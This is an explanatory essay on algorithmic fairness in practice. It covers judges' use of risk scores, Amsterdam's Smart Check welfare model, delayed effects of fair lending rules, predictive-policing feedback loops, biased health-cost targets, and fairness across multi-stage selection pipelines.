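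Yi-Jen Ho's separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions found that recommendations made low-risk defendants more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. Both this finding and Stevenson and Doleac's can be true, despite their apparent conflict, because Ho's figures cover defendants who received a recommendation, while Stevenson and Doleac's total also includes those who did not. Ho also found that judges disproportionately refused alternatives to incarceration for low-risk Black defendants, who served about a month longer on average than similar white defendants.

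The university also reports that 14% of defendants reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative sentence, compared with about 26% when the judge rejected it. It concludes that following the tool's advice reduces reoffending. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because judges may have rejected the advice for defendants who seemed more likely to reoffend.

### Sometimes discretion narrows a gap

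Judges in Virginia also used their discretion to protect young defendants from the tool. Because young people reoffend more often, the checklist gave 13 points to anyone under 30, compared with nine for five or more previous spells in prison or jail. But courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac compared judges' actual decisions with a simulation in which judges sentenced strictly by score and guideline.

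| Change in the probability of incarceration | What judges did | Simulated full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants under 23, relative to older defendants | up 4 points | up 15 points |
| Black defendants, relative to white defendants | no detectable change | up 3.7 points, but sensitive to assumptions |

A county with a 20-point gap like the one in the invented example could make the recommendations binding. This would remove any gap due to judges' discretion, but it would also carry every disparity in the scores into the decisions. In Virginia, for example, among defendants whose guideline sentence was prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classified as low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Employment and marital status, which are not criminal conduct, explained a good part of the racial difference in scores.

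People using their discretion may also draw on information that the model lacks. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with child protection workers, reports suggestive evidence from the workers' discussion notes that they redirected investigations toward children who were more likely to be harmed, whatever risk the algorithm predicted. An auditor therefore has to find out who benefits from overrides and why, because a high override rate is not in itself a sign of unfairness.

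Like judges, the pretrial officers who administer risk assessments depart from the tool's advice. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) traces their overrides to personal, professional and organizational pressures, and concludes that these tools are unlikely to guarantee racial or economic equity in the long term. An auditor who compares the tool's recommendations with the judges' decisions could easily blame the judges for a gap that began with the officers.

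### What experiments add

Court records show what judges decided but not how they used the risk score. In an experiment, researchers can show the score to some people and withhold it from others. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public recruited online to estimate defendants' risk before trial, with or without an algorithm's help. They found two disparities, which they called "disparate interactions". The algorithm raised people's estimates more when the defendant was Black, and people who departed from its score were more likely to go above it for Black defendants than for white ones.

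A later experiment reproduced only one of the two disparities, so which disparities appear may depend on the task or the participants. If Albright is right that judges value political cover, online experiments also leave out one of the main reasons judges respond to recommendations, because volunteers don't answer to voters. These experiments are better evidence that people can use the same score unequally than of how large the effect is in court.

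Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, examined the common practice of leaving a protected characteristic out of a prediction to reduce bias. In their mathematical model, where a biased person makes the final decision with the help of the prediction, this may fail to reduce disparities in the decisions and may even increase them.

Suppose men and women applying for a job are equally able, with an average score of 60, but the employer wrongly believes that women average 50. A model that ignores sex predicts a score of 60 for one woman. The employer suspects that the model has missed something about women, averages its prediction with their own belief, and arrives at 55. If the developers instead build a model from data on women specifically, and it also predicts 60, the employer has less reason to correct it. They might then give their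 own belief a weight of only a tenth and arrive at 59. The model that uses sex produces the smaller gap because the employer relies less on their prejudice.

Gillis and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which predictions that used gender-specific information reduced the average gender gap in people's decisions. The result depends on how the decision-maker is biased. An employer who distrusts any prediction that mentions sex might behave differently, and a model that uses sex could also transmit bias from its training data. But the work shows that developers cannot assume that making a model look fairer will make decisions fairer.

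### Recommendations that stay fair when people ignore some of them

One technical response is to design algorithms that do no harm even when people follow their recommendations selectively. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, call an algorithm compliance-robustly fair if the gap between groups in the final decisions is guaranteed to be no larger than it was without the algorithm, whichever recommendations people follow.

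Suppose that before the county bought its tool, judges released 70 of the 100 low-risk defendants in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B. The tool recommends release for all 200, so it treats the groups equally. But if judges follow it only for group A, they will release all 100 in group A and still only 50 in group B, and the gap will grow from 20 percentage points to 50.

A more cautious tool could recommend what the judges would have done anyway for group A, and recommend release for 20 more defendants in group B. The gap stays at 20 points if the judges ignore the tool and disappears if they always follow it. If they follow it for only some defendants, they will release between 50 and 70 people in group B, so the gap can't exceed 20 points.

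The drawback of the cautious tool is that it doesn't recommend release for some low-risk defendants whom the judges were detaining. It leaves out all 30 in group A, because their release could widen the gap, and 30 of the 50 in group B. A tool that recommended release for everyone would have given all 80 a chance of release. Ge and colleagues prove that sometimes no algorithm can be fair when considered alone, compliance-robustly fair, and more accurate than the unaided human all at once. In such cases, they think it may be better to drop the usual requirement that the algorithm be fair by itself.

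The guarantee also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the developers know how people would decide without the tool, which is difficult in a new court or after a change in the law. The second is that someone who does not follow a recommendation will decide as they would have without the tool. Virginia's judges seem to have violated the second assumption, since they gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores even though the tool recommended nothing new for them. An algorithm designed around a simple choice between following and ignoring advice does not protect against this ripple effect.

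### Insufficient, but not irrelevant

The evidence shows that a fair model is not sufficient for fair decisions. Kentucky is the clearest case, because defendants with the same score received the same recommendation but different bail. The model's own fairness still matters, however. In these two states, moving a defendant across a cut-off measurably changed the decision, even though judges overrode many of the recommendations. Narayanan's claim that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people is therefore too strong for these states.

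A biased model can therefore affect decisions without controlling them. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates that a machine learning model for New York City would recommend releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, even though its training data did not include race. If judges followed 80% of the release recommendations in each group and released nobody else, they would treat the recommendations evenhandedly but still produce a gap of 6.4 points. Judges might offset such a bias, as Virginia's judges offset part of the effect on young defendants, but a court cannot be sure that they will favor the group the model disadvantages.

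These findings support widening the scope of fairness assessments, but they are not evidence against using metrics. Economists used metrics to find the gaps in Kentucky and Virginia, comparing rates across groups for bail decisions and sentences as well as for scores.

They also give a county with a 20-point gap a way to look for its source. The county should first compare the recommendations for defendants with similar risks, and then compare how often each judge follows them for each group. If the gap appears within individual courts, judges may be treating similar defendants differently. If it nearly vanishes within courts, as it did in Kentucky, telling each judge to treat the groups alike will achieve little, because most may already be doing so. The county would then have to ask why some courts follow the recommendations so much less often than others.

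## Does fairness last once it has been achieved?

In Kentucky, a racial gap opened because a new law changed how judges responded to an unchanged checklist. A system can also pass a fairness test and later fail it without anyone intending a change. This happened in Amsterdam, where the city built a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. The most detailed account of the numbers is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a 2025 analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals.

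### What Amsterdam set out to do

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigated, while avoiding bias and doing better than caseworkers. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

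Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They also chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions people can trace to particular features. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

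The training data were weaker. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so they covered only people staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model could have learned to do the same.

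### Which errors the city counted

The city chose to equalise what it called the false positive share, the proportion of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered requiring flags to be equally accurate for each group, but decided this had more to do with the model's efficiency than with harm to vulnerable people.

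In the first test, the city ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged applications to see which flags were right, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
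| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. But a larger share of the flags against Dutch applicants were wrong, so the model was biased against them by that measure. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

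The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did not need investigating. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating. With base rates like these, the city could have met its own standard and still left a large gap in false positive rates. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would have flagged about 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 28% of the Dutch ones.

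### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, so that some records counted more than others. It gave less weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among applicants who were not investigation-worthy, it did the reverse.

Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, with 60 of the non-Western people and 50 of the Western people labelled "investigation-worthy". The developers could give each of those 60 a weight of about 0.92 and each of the other 40 non-Western people a weight of 1.125. Each of the 50 investigation-worthy Western people would get a weight of 1.1, and each of the other 50 a weight of 0.9. Both groups would then contain the equivalent of 55 investigation-worthy people and 45 others, so the model would be less likely to learn to treat features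 associated with nationality as signs of a bad application.

When the city tested the reweighted model, the share of people wrongly flagged was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. The model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between these two groups. A gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city was not checking, had also grown.

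Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that a correction for nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women. The city had also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

The Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer features and leave out age. In March 2022, however, it asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and did not tell the elected city council about the project until March 2023, the month it had planned to start the pilot.

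### The gaps reverse

Lighthouse Reports dates the live pilot to June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, gives April to July. Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags could now lead to a full investigation. An enforcement officer checked each flag before a colleague began the investigation, and a third employee made the final decision on the benefit.

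The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations, and its flags were hardly more accurate than caseworkers'.

The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later explained that it would have been hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

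### Competing explanations

A badly set threshold probably explains why the model flagged so many people. Suppose half the cases in the training data merit investigation, but only 7% of ordinary applications do. If the features are otherwise just as informative, a score that means a 56% chance of meriting investigation in the training data means about a 9% chance among ordinary applications. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 instead of 0.56.

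Lighthouse Reports agrees that the threshold was probably too low but finds the reversal harder to explain. The low threshold could also have contributed to the reversal, though nobody has shown that it did, because groups can differ in how their scores are spread. If many Dutch applicants scored just above 0.56 and many non-Dutch applicants scored much higher, raising the threshold would have removed more wrong flags for the Dutch group.

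The gap between men and women could also be due to chance. The written analysis gives it as a ratio, without a margin of error. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the gap would be 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be noise. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, the gap would be 2.1 times its standard error, just past the usual cutoff of 1.96. The same 22% relative difference is therefore stronger evidence when the model wrongly flags more people.

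The labels may also have affected the result, because the city's metric depended on the same kind of judgment that had made its training labels unreliable. A flag counted as wrong only if someone decided that the application did not merit investigation. If officers were quicker to accept flags against non-Dutch applicants, fewer of those flags would have counted as wrong, and the model would have looked biased against Dutch applicants.

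Finally, the applicants or the procedure may have changed. The first test used applications that were more than a year old by the time of the pilot, and checks that had no consequences. Comparing the model with caseworkers during the pilot would have helped, because a change in the applicants might have affected the caseworkers' errors too. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which ruled out such a comparison, but the Pulitzer Center story describes a person reviewing the same applications.

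The evidence does not identify a single cause. It also does not show that the model was fair in 2022 and became unfair through drift, a change over time in the cases a model receives or in how well it fits them. The city had trouble reproducing some of its earlier results for the journalists. The reweighted model may have passed its first test partly because that test did not represent ordinary applications. Either way, passing the test was a poor predictor of the model's results in use.

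### What monitoring caught

Amsterdam consulted experts and residents as well as testing the model, but this broad process did not prevent the failure, partly because the city overruled the Participation Council. However, the council objected to the project as a whole and did not predict that the gaps would reverse. The city discovered the reversal by reapplying its chosen metric to new applicants.

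When monitoring the model, the city did not check whether it treated parents differently. Lighthouse Reports found that it did. Stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own test had found biased against women and Dutch people. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

Amsterdam's failure is known largely because the city looked for it. Rotterdam told the journalists it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. An early result can also stay on the public record after the evidence no longer supports it. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than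 the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### How equal lending can lower later scores

The pilot was too short for Smart Check's decisions to have much effect on who applied or what they were like. Over longer periods, decisions can change the people a system assesses. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model of bank lending to show that when this happens, a fairness rule can harm the group it is supposed to help.

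Each applicant repays a loan with probability ρ. In their simulation, repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so the expected change is

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ).

This is positive when ρ is above two-thirds. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If it earns one unit on a repaid loan, its expected profit is

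ρ − 4(1 − ρ),

which is positive only when ρ is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore not make loans that lower the borrower's expected score. But it will refuse people with a ρ between two-thirds and 80%, whose scores would rise on average if they got a loan.

In an invented example, group A has 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75% chance, and 60 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay, and applicants who get no loan keep the same score.

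| Members of group A who get a loan | Average change in the whole group's score |
|---|---|
| 20 (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40 | +14.3 |
| 60 | +2.3 |
| 70 | −3.8 |

Suppose group B has 1,000 members, and 700 of them have a 90% chance of repaying. The bank would choose to lend to 70% of group B but only 20% of group A. It could reach statistical parity by lending to only 20% of group B, but refusing 500 good customers would cost it 250 units of profit. Lending to 70% of group A instead would cost only 65. The bank will therefore lend to 70% of both groups, and group A's average score will fall.

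Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Statistical parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but unrestricted profit-seeking and requiring equal true positive rates did not. When a default cost the bank ten times what it earned on a repaid loan, none of the rules lowered that average.

They also proved that no single rule is always best. Requiring equal true positive rates can harm a group that statistical parity would help, and can even lead a bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would without the rule. Parity rules do better when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay. For example, a borrower whom the bank gives a 60% chance of repaying might really have a 75% chance, so a loan that looks harmful would help on average.

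If a regulator can predict these effects, it can aim directly for the best outcome for the disadvantaged group, subject to a limit on the bank's loss of profit. In the invented example, it would ask the bank to lend to 40 members of group A. Formal methods can therefore account for effects over time, since Liu and colleagues still use selection and error rates and add an estimate of what happens to people afterward.

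The estimate is also the weakest part, because the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumed rather than measured from what happened to borrowers. The model covers one round of lending, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that over longer periods the wider economy might matter more than the bank's decisions. The model is good evidence that a parity rule can backfire, but it does not show how often this happens.

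### When a fairer policy helps both sides

Fairness rules can also do good over time. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) extended the lending model and found conditions in which putting more weight on fairness eventually benefits the bank too.

With the same numbers as before, an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying falls just short of the bank's 80% requirement. Lending to them would lose the bank only 0.05 units on average and raise their score by an average of about 28 points. If they repay, they will probably be a profitable customer next time, and if they default, the bank can refuse them next time and lose nothing more.

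Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this for "Rawlsian" fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which aims to improve the position of the worse-off group and never lowers either group's acceptance rate. Suppose that lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point makes them, on average, less costly to the bank later than refusing them would. Then giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake even from the bank's point of view, because some fairer policy will later do at least as well on both the bank's costs and fairness, and better on at least one. The result needs stronger conditions for rules that aim for equality between groups, because a bank can also satisfy those rules by refusing good applicants from the better-off group.

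This is compatible with the earlier result. The bank can gain from lending to people just below its 80% requirement, while average scores fall when it lends to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying. A small move toward fairness can therefore help both the bank and the disadvantaged group, even where full statistical parity would harm that group. However, the comparison covers only what happens when applicants return, so it leaves out the bank's losses in the first round.

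Valdrighi and colleagues also warn about measuring a bank's success by the accuracy of its predictions. Borrowers who default become easier to classify as bad risks, so if the bank approves more people and many default, its later predictions may become more accurate because those people are worse off. An auditor who saw only the improved accuracy might mistake this for progress.

### Feedback loops in policing

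A system's decisions can also change the records without changing the people, as with the factory inspectors who find more errors wherever managers send them. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out how far such a feedback loop can go.

In one model, a police officer visits one of two neighborhoods each day. The officer chooses by drawing a ball from an urn that contains red balls for neighborhood A and black balls for neighborhood B, then returns the ball. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same color, which makes future visits to that neighborhood more likely.

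Even if crime is equally common in both places, the urn's final mix of red and black balls is random and won't reliably be half and half. The odds of each mix depend on how many balls of each color the urn started with, so a chance imbalance in the early records can last forever.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B then produces 52% of the new records when it receives half the visits, and 62% when it receives 60%. Because B's share of the new records is always larger than its share of the visits, its share of the visits keeps growing until the officer almost always goes to B.

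Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation using estimates of drug use in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. If police were divided in proportion to those estimates, 56.7% would go to the first area, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

The remedy is to leave some of the discovered crimes out of the data. If police go to A on 90% of days and B on 10%, the system should discard 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those in B. Each area then contributes to the records as if it had received the same number of visits. When the researchers filtered the data this way for a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, its simulated predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio, without any change to the program itself.

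Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction assumes officers who visit an area discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers stop people more readily in one neighborhood than another, counting visits will not remove the distortion, and the correction may fail.

Welfare checks can create a similar loop. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Dutch human rights institute, explains that checking one group more often can uncover more violations in it and so give a distorted and stigmatizing picture of the group. If Amsterdam had kept Smart Check and retrained it on the investigations it prompted, the model would have learned mostly about the kinds of people it already flagged.

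Checking some applicants at random would help break the loop, because the city would also learn about people with low scores. But it would mean investigating people nobody had reason to suspect. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant at home, which avoided selective checks but intruded on everyone. Random choices would be harder to defend in other settings. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of deciding bail by tossing a coin.

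### From prediction to adjustment

Recent work confirms that a system that starts out fair may not stay fair, but it has not produced a reliable way to predict whether it will. *FairSense* (2025) offers a simulation tool that helps developers identify which design choices and outside conditions most affect a system's fairness over time. It also acknowledges that accurately predicting long-term fairness is difficult because developers would need to understand precisely how the system's surroundings will respond.

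Another approach depends less on an accurate initial forecast. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) treats fairness as a goal that a system keeps adjusting toward as conditions change, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Its survey of the literature is fairly favorable to this approach, but it also raises the question of how to choose the target. Amsterdam could have adjusted Smart Check every month to keep false positive shares equal and still not have noticed the gap for parents or improved its subjective labels.

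Most of this research is still theory and simulation. Measuring change in a working system takes years of records, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that there is little evidence of how public-sector AI behaves inside the organizations that use it. Its audit of a public employment agency uses five years of real decisions, so it can compare groups at each stage of recruitment and show whether the gaps change. Amsterdam's pilot had a few months of data, which was enough to show that the gaps had reversed but not whether they would have stayed reversed.

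## Where should unfairness be corrected?

Amsterdam tried to make Smart Check fairer by reweighting its training data. By then the city had decided what the model should predict and which past investigations it would learn from. It could have intervened earlier, for example by asking several officers to label each case. It could also have looked beyond the project and asked whether the welfare rules themselves made honest mistakes more likely for some groups.

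Researchers disagree about whether to correct unfairness in the model, earlier in the project, or in the social conditions that produced the data. A city could do all three, but each would take money and attention from the others and need different people to do the work.

### Correcting the model

Corrections to a model are popular partly because developers can usually make them without anyone else's cooperation. A bank's data scientists can set a new threshold this week, but they can't change how employers pay people. Unfairness can enter at several points, so developers might also hope to remove more of it by applying several corrections in a row.

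Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested this hope in *Cascaded Debiasing*. They used nine standard corrections. Two change the data, four change the training and three change the outputs. They applied these singly and in 50 combinations to four benchmark data sets, including the COMPAS records, and scored the results on nine fairness metrics.

More corrections helped on average. The gap between groups was below one percentage point in about 2% of cases with no correction and 12% with three. But a single correction beat two in 44% of comparisons, and three did no better than two overall and made the model's predictions worse in 75% of comparisons. It also mattered which corrections were combined. One combination of three appeared among the ten best more often than any other, but replacing its last step produced the combination that appeared most often among the ten worst.

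Some corrections narrowed a gap by making people worse off. In data on American incomes, 13 corrections or combinations of corrections narrowed the gap between men's and women's false negative rates, meaning the share of high earners whom the model misclassified as low earners. In ten of the 13, the rate rose for at least one sex. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of high-earning men and 30% of high-earning women. A developer could reduce the gap to zero, the best possible result on this metric, by making the model misclassify 30% of the men too, but this would not help any of the women.

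Ghai and colleagues used one simple type of model with default settings, so a careful developer might get better results. They also point out that lost accuracy matters less to someone who thinks past injustice has distorted the recorded outcomes, because accuracy only measures agreement with those records. But a developer who believes this has a reason to question the records before adjusting the model.

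### Changing the prediction target

The best evidence for correcting a problem earlier comes from the health program behind the Turing workbook's example. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. They could see the algorithm's inputs and predictions, which outside researchers rarely can.

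The algorithm used insurance records, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the program if their predicted costs were in the top 3%. It also referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The scores were roughly calibrated for cost. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score that automatically qualified patients, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe illness in Black patients at the same score, including diabetes and kidney failure.

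Both findings hold because less money went to Black patients' care. Care for a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than care for a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Any model that predicted cost accurately would therefore understate Black patients' needs, and improving its cost predictions would not have helped.

To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models on the same records in the same way, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

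| Prediction target | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled Black patients' share. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. Whether that is a loss depends on the program's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable target because the program was partly meant to save money.

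The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, and still left race out of the model, the excess fell 84% to 7,758.

The researchers also simulated removing the bias by repeatedly replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. This raised Black patients' share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. People often cite this increase, which measures the size of the original problem. Neither of the new targets achieved so large a change.

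The doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

These results concern which patients a model selects and do not show that anyone became healthier. The new target also misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed.

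A model's inputs can matter as well as its target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the program to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a model identifies. Suppose people who live far from a hospital spend less on care but are just as ill as everyone else. Adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost but make it worse at finding people in need.

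### Why fair stages can produce an unfair whole

Choosing a better target fixes one decision, but many outcomes depend on several decisions in a row. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a company.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Interviewed | 500 (50% of applicants) | 400 (40%) | 80% |
| Hired | 100 (20% of those interviewed) | 64 (16%) | 80% |
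| Hired, out of all applicants | 10% | 6.4% | 64% |

A selection process can fail the four-fifths rule even when each of its stages satisfies it. If one group's pass rate is 80% of another's at each of two stages, the overall ratio is 64%, and a third such stage would lower it to 51%. An auditor who checked each stage separately would find no violation.

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, prove that such ratios multiply if an analyst judges every stage by how it treats people who are qualified for the job. They explain why that condition often fails. The people who select candidates for interview may look only for a good résumé, and some well-qualified applicants have poor résumés because nobody taught them to write one.

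This can make a process unfair even if each stage is perfect by its own standard. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants who could do the job well, but 90 of those in group A have a good résumé and only 60 of those in group B do. If the company interviews everyone with a good résumé and hires every interviewee who could do the job well, it hires 90% of the capable applicants in group A and 60% of those in group B.

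Correcting a later stage can't always make up for unfairness at an earlier one. If only one or two minority applicants reach the interviews, hiring all of them may still leave the company far from a fair result. But when enough of them get through, where the company makes the correction may matter less than advocates of early intervention suggest. In one example from Bower and colleagues, a company has 100 applicants, ten of them from a minority, and it interviews 20 and hires two. Tripling minority applicants' relative chances at either the interview stage or the hiring stage gives an average of 0.5 minority hires, so the company could choose between the stages for other reasons, such as which preference the public is more likely to accept.

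An auditor can measure the overall gap with ordinary statistics but needs records from every stage, which are difficult to get when different organizations control them. A lender that uses a credit bureau's scores may see only its own decisions, and the bureau may not know who received a loan.

### Finding the cause is harder than it sounds

Early correction is usually harder than it was in the health program, where Obermeyer and colleagues had found one clear cause and could test a remedy. Most developers start with a gap between groups that they can't yet explain.

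*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* surveyed existing research and found that most of it concerned the modeling stage, especially ways to correct the model. Researchers had paid much less attention to whether a project was viable, what it should predict, and how to monitor it in use. They had also largely ignored how the stages affect one another. Developers who want to correct a problem early therefore have fewer tools than those who correct the model itself.

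The paper's main practical example is Upstart, a US company that uses a model to assess loan applicants. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, worried that the model could discriminate by race because it used applicants' education, including which college they attended. In 2020 Upstart, the NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to an investigation, which found a legally relevant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants.

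Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a company may have to replace its model if someone finds a less discriminatory one that serves its purpose equally well. The investigators ruled out standard fairness techniques, apparently because many of these use race to adjust the model, which could itself be illegal. Instead they built models with different subsets of the inputs and used race only to compare disparities among the finished models.

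The investigators found a less discriminatory model, but it predicted less well, and it was unclear whether the loss was small enough for the model to count as equivalent. The search took so long that Upstart had updated its own model before they finished. According to *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, tools that covered every stage of the pipeline might have led the investigators to a better model sooner. That is plausible, but nobody tested it on Upstart's model. The delay is a problem for any method, because an investigation that takes longer than the interval between updates will describe an old system.

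The paper also reports a class exercise with 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one machine learning course. After a lecture of about 45 minutes on how choices at each stage can cause harm, they formed small teams, picked an area such as lending or child welfare, and had 30 minutes to identify a harm, its likely causes and possible remedies.

The students struggled at every step. On the organ transplant team, some said that the model should decide who ought to receive an organ, while others said that it should predict who would receive one. The child welfare team suggested that its tool harmed Black families because it had only three racial categories, although it is hard to see how that could cause the harm. As a remedy, the team proposed choosing the training cases at random. Several teams simply blamed "biased data" and recommended collecting more data.

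The exercise had no comparison group, and the students had no model or data to examine, so it does not show that experienced teams would do as badly with months to investigate. But the students had just heard a lecture on where to look for the causes of unfairness, so their poor results are good evidence against assuming that this knowledge is enough to find them.

### The case for looking beyond the project

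A team that found every mistake in its own project might still leave the largest source of unfairness in place. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that most fairness metrics derive from theories of distributive justice. Kasirzadeh draws instead on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's work on structural injustice, meaning disadvantage that social institutions and conditions produce even when no one intends to discriminate.

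Suppose a single mother applies for a loan, and the bank's model correctly predicts that she has a high risk of default. She has little savings because rents are high near her job, and she has gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Her landlord charges the market rent, her employers treated her like everyone else, and the bank's model is calibrated. Nobody has discriminated against her, but together these institutions have left her with few options, while people with family wealth can borrow cheaply and buy the homes that others rent.

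If the bank equalized its error rates, it might lend to a few more people like her, but this would not change the rents or the childcare, so next year's applicants would arrive with the same disadvantages. If she received a loan and defaulted, she might be worse off than before. On this view, an analyst who asks only how the bank distributes loans takes for granted the conditions that most need correction.

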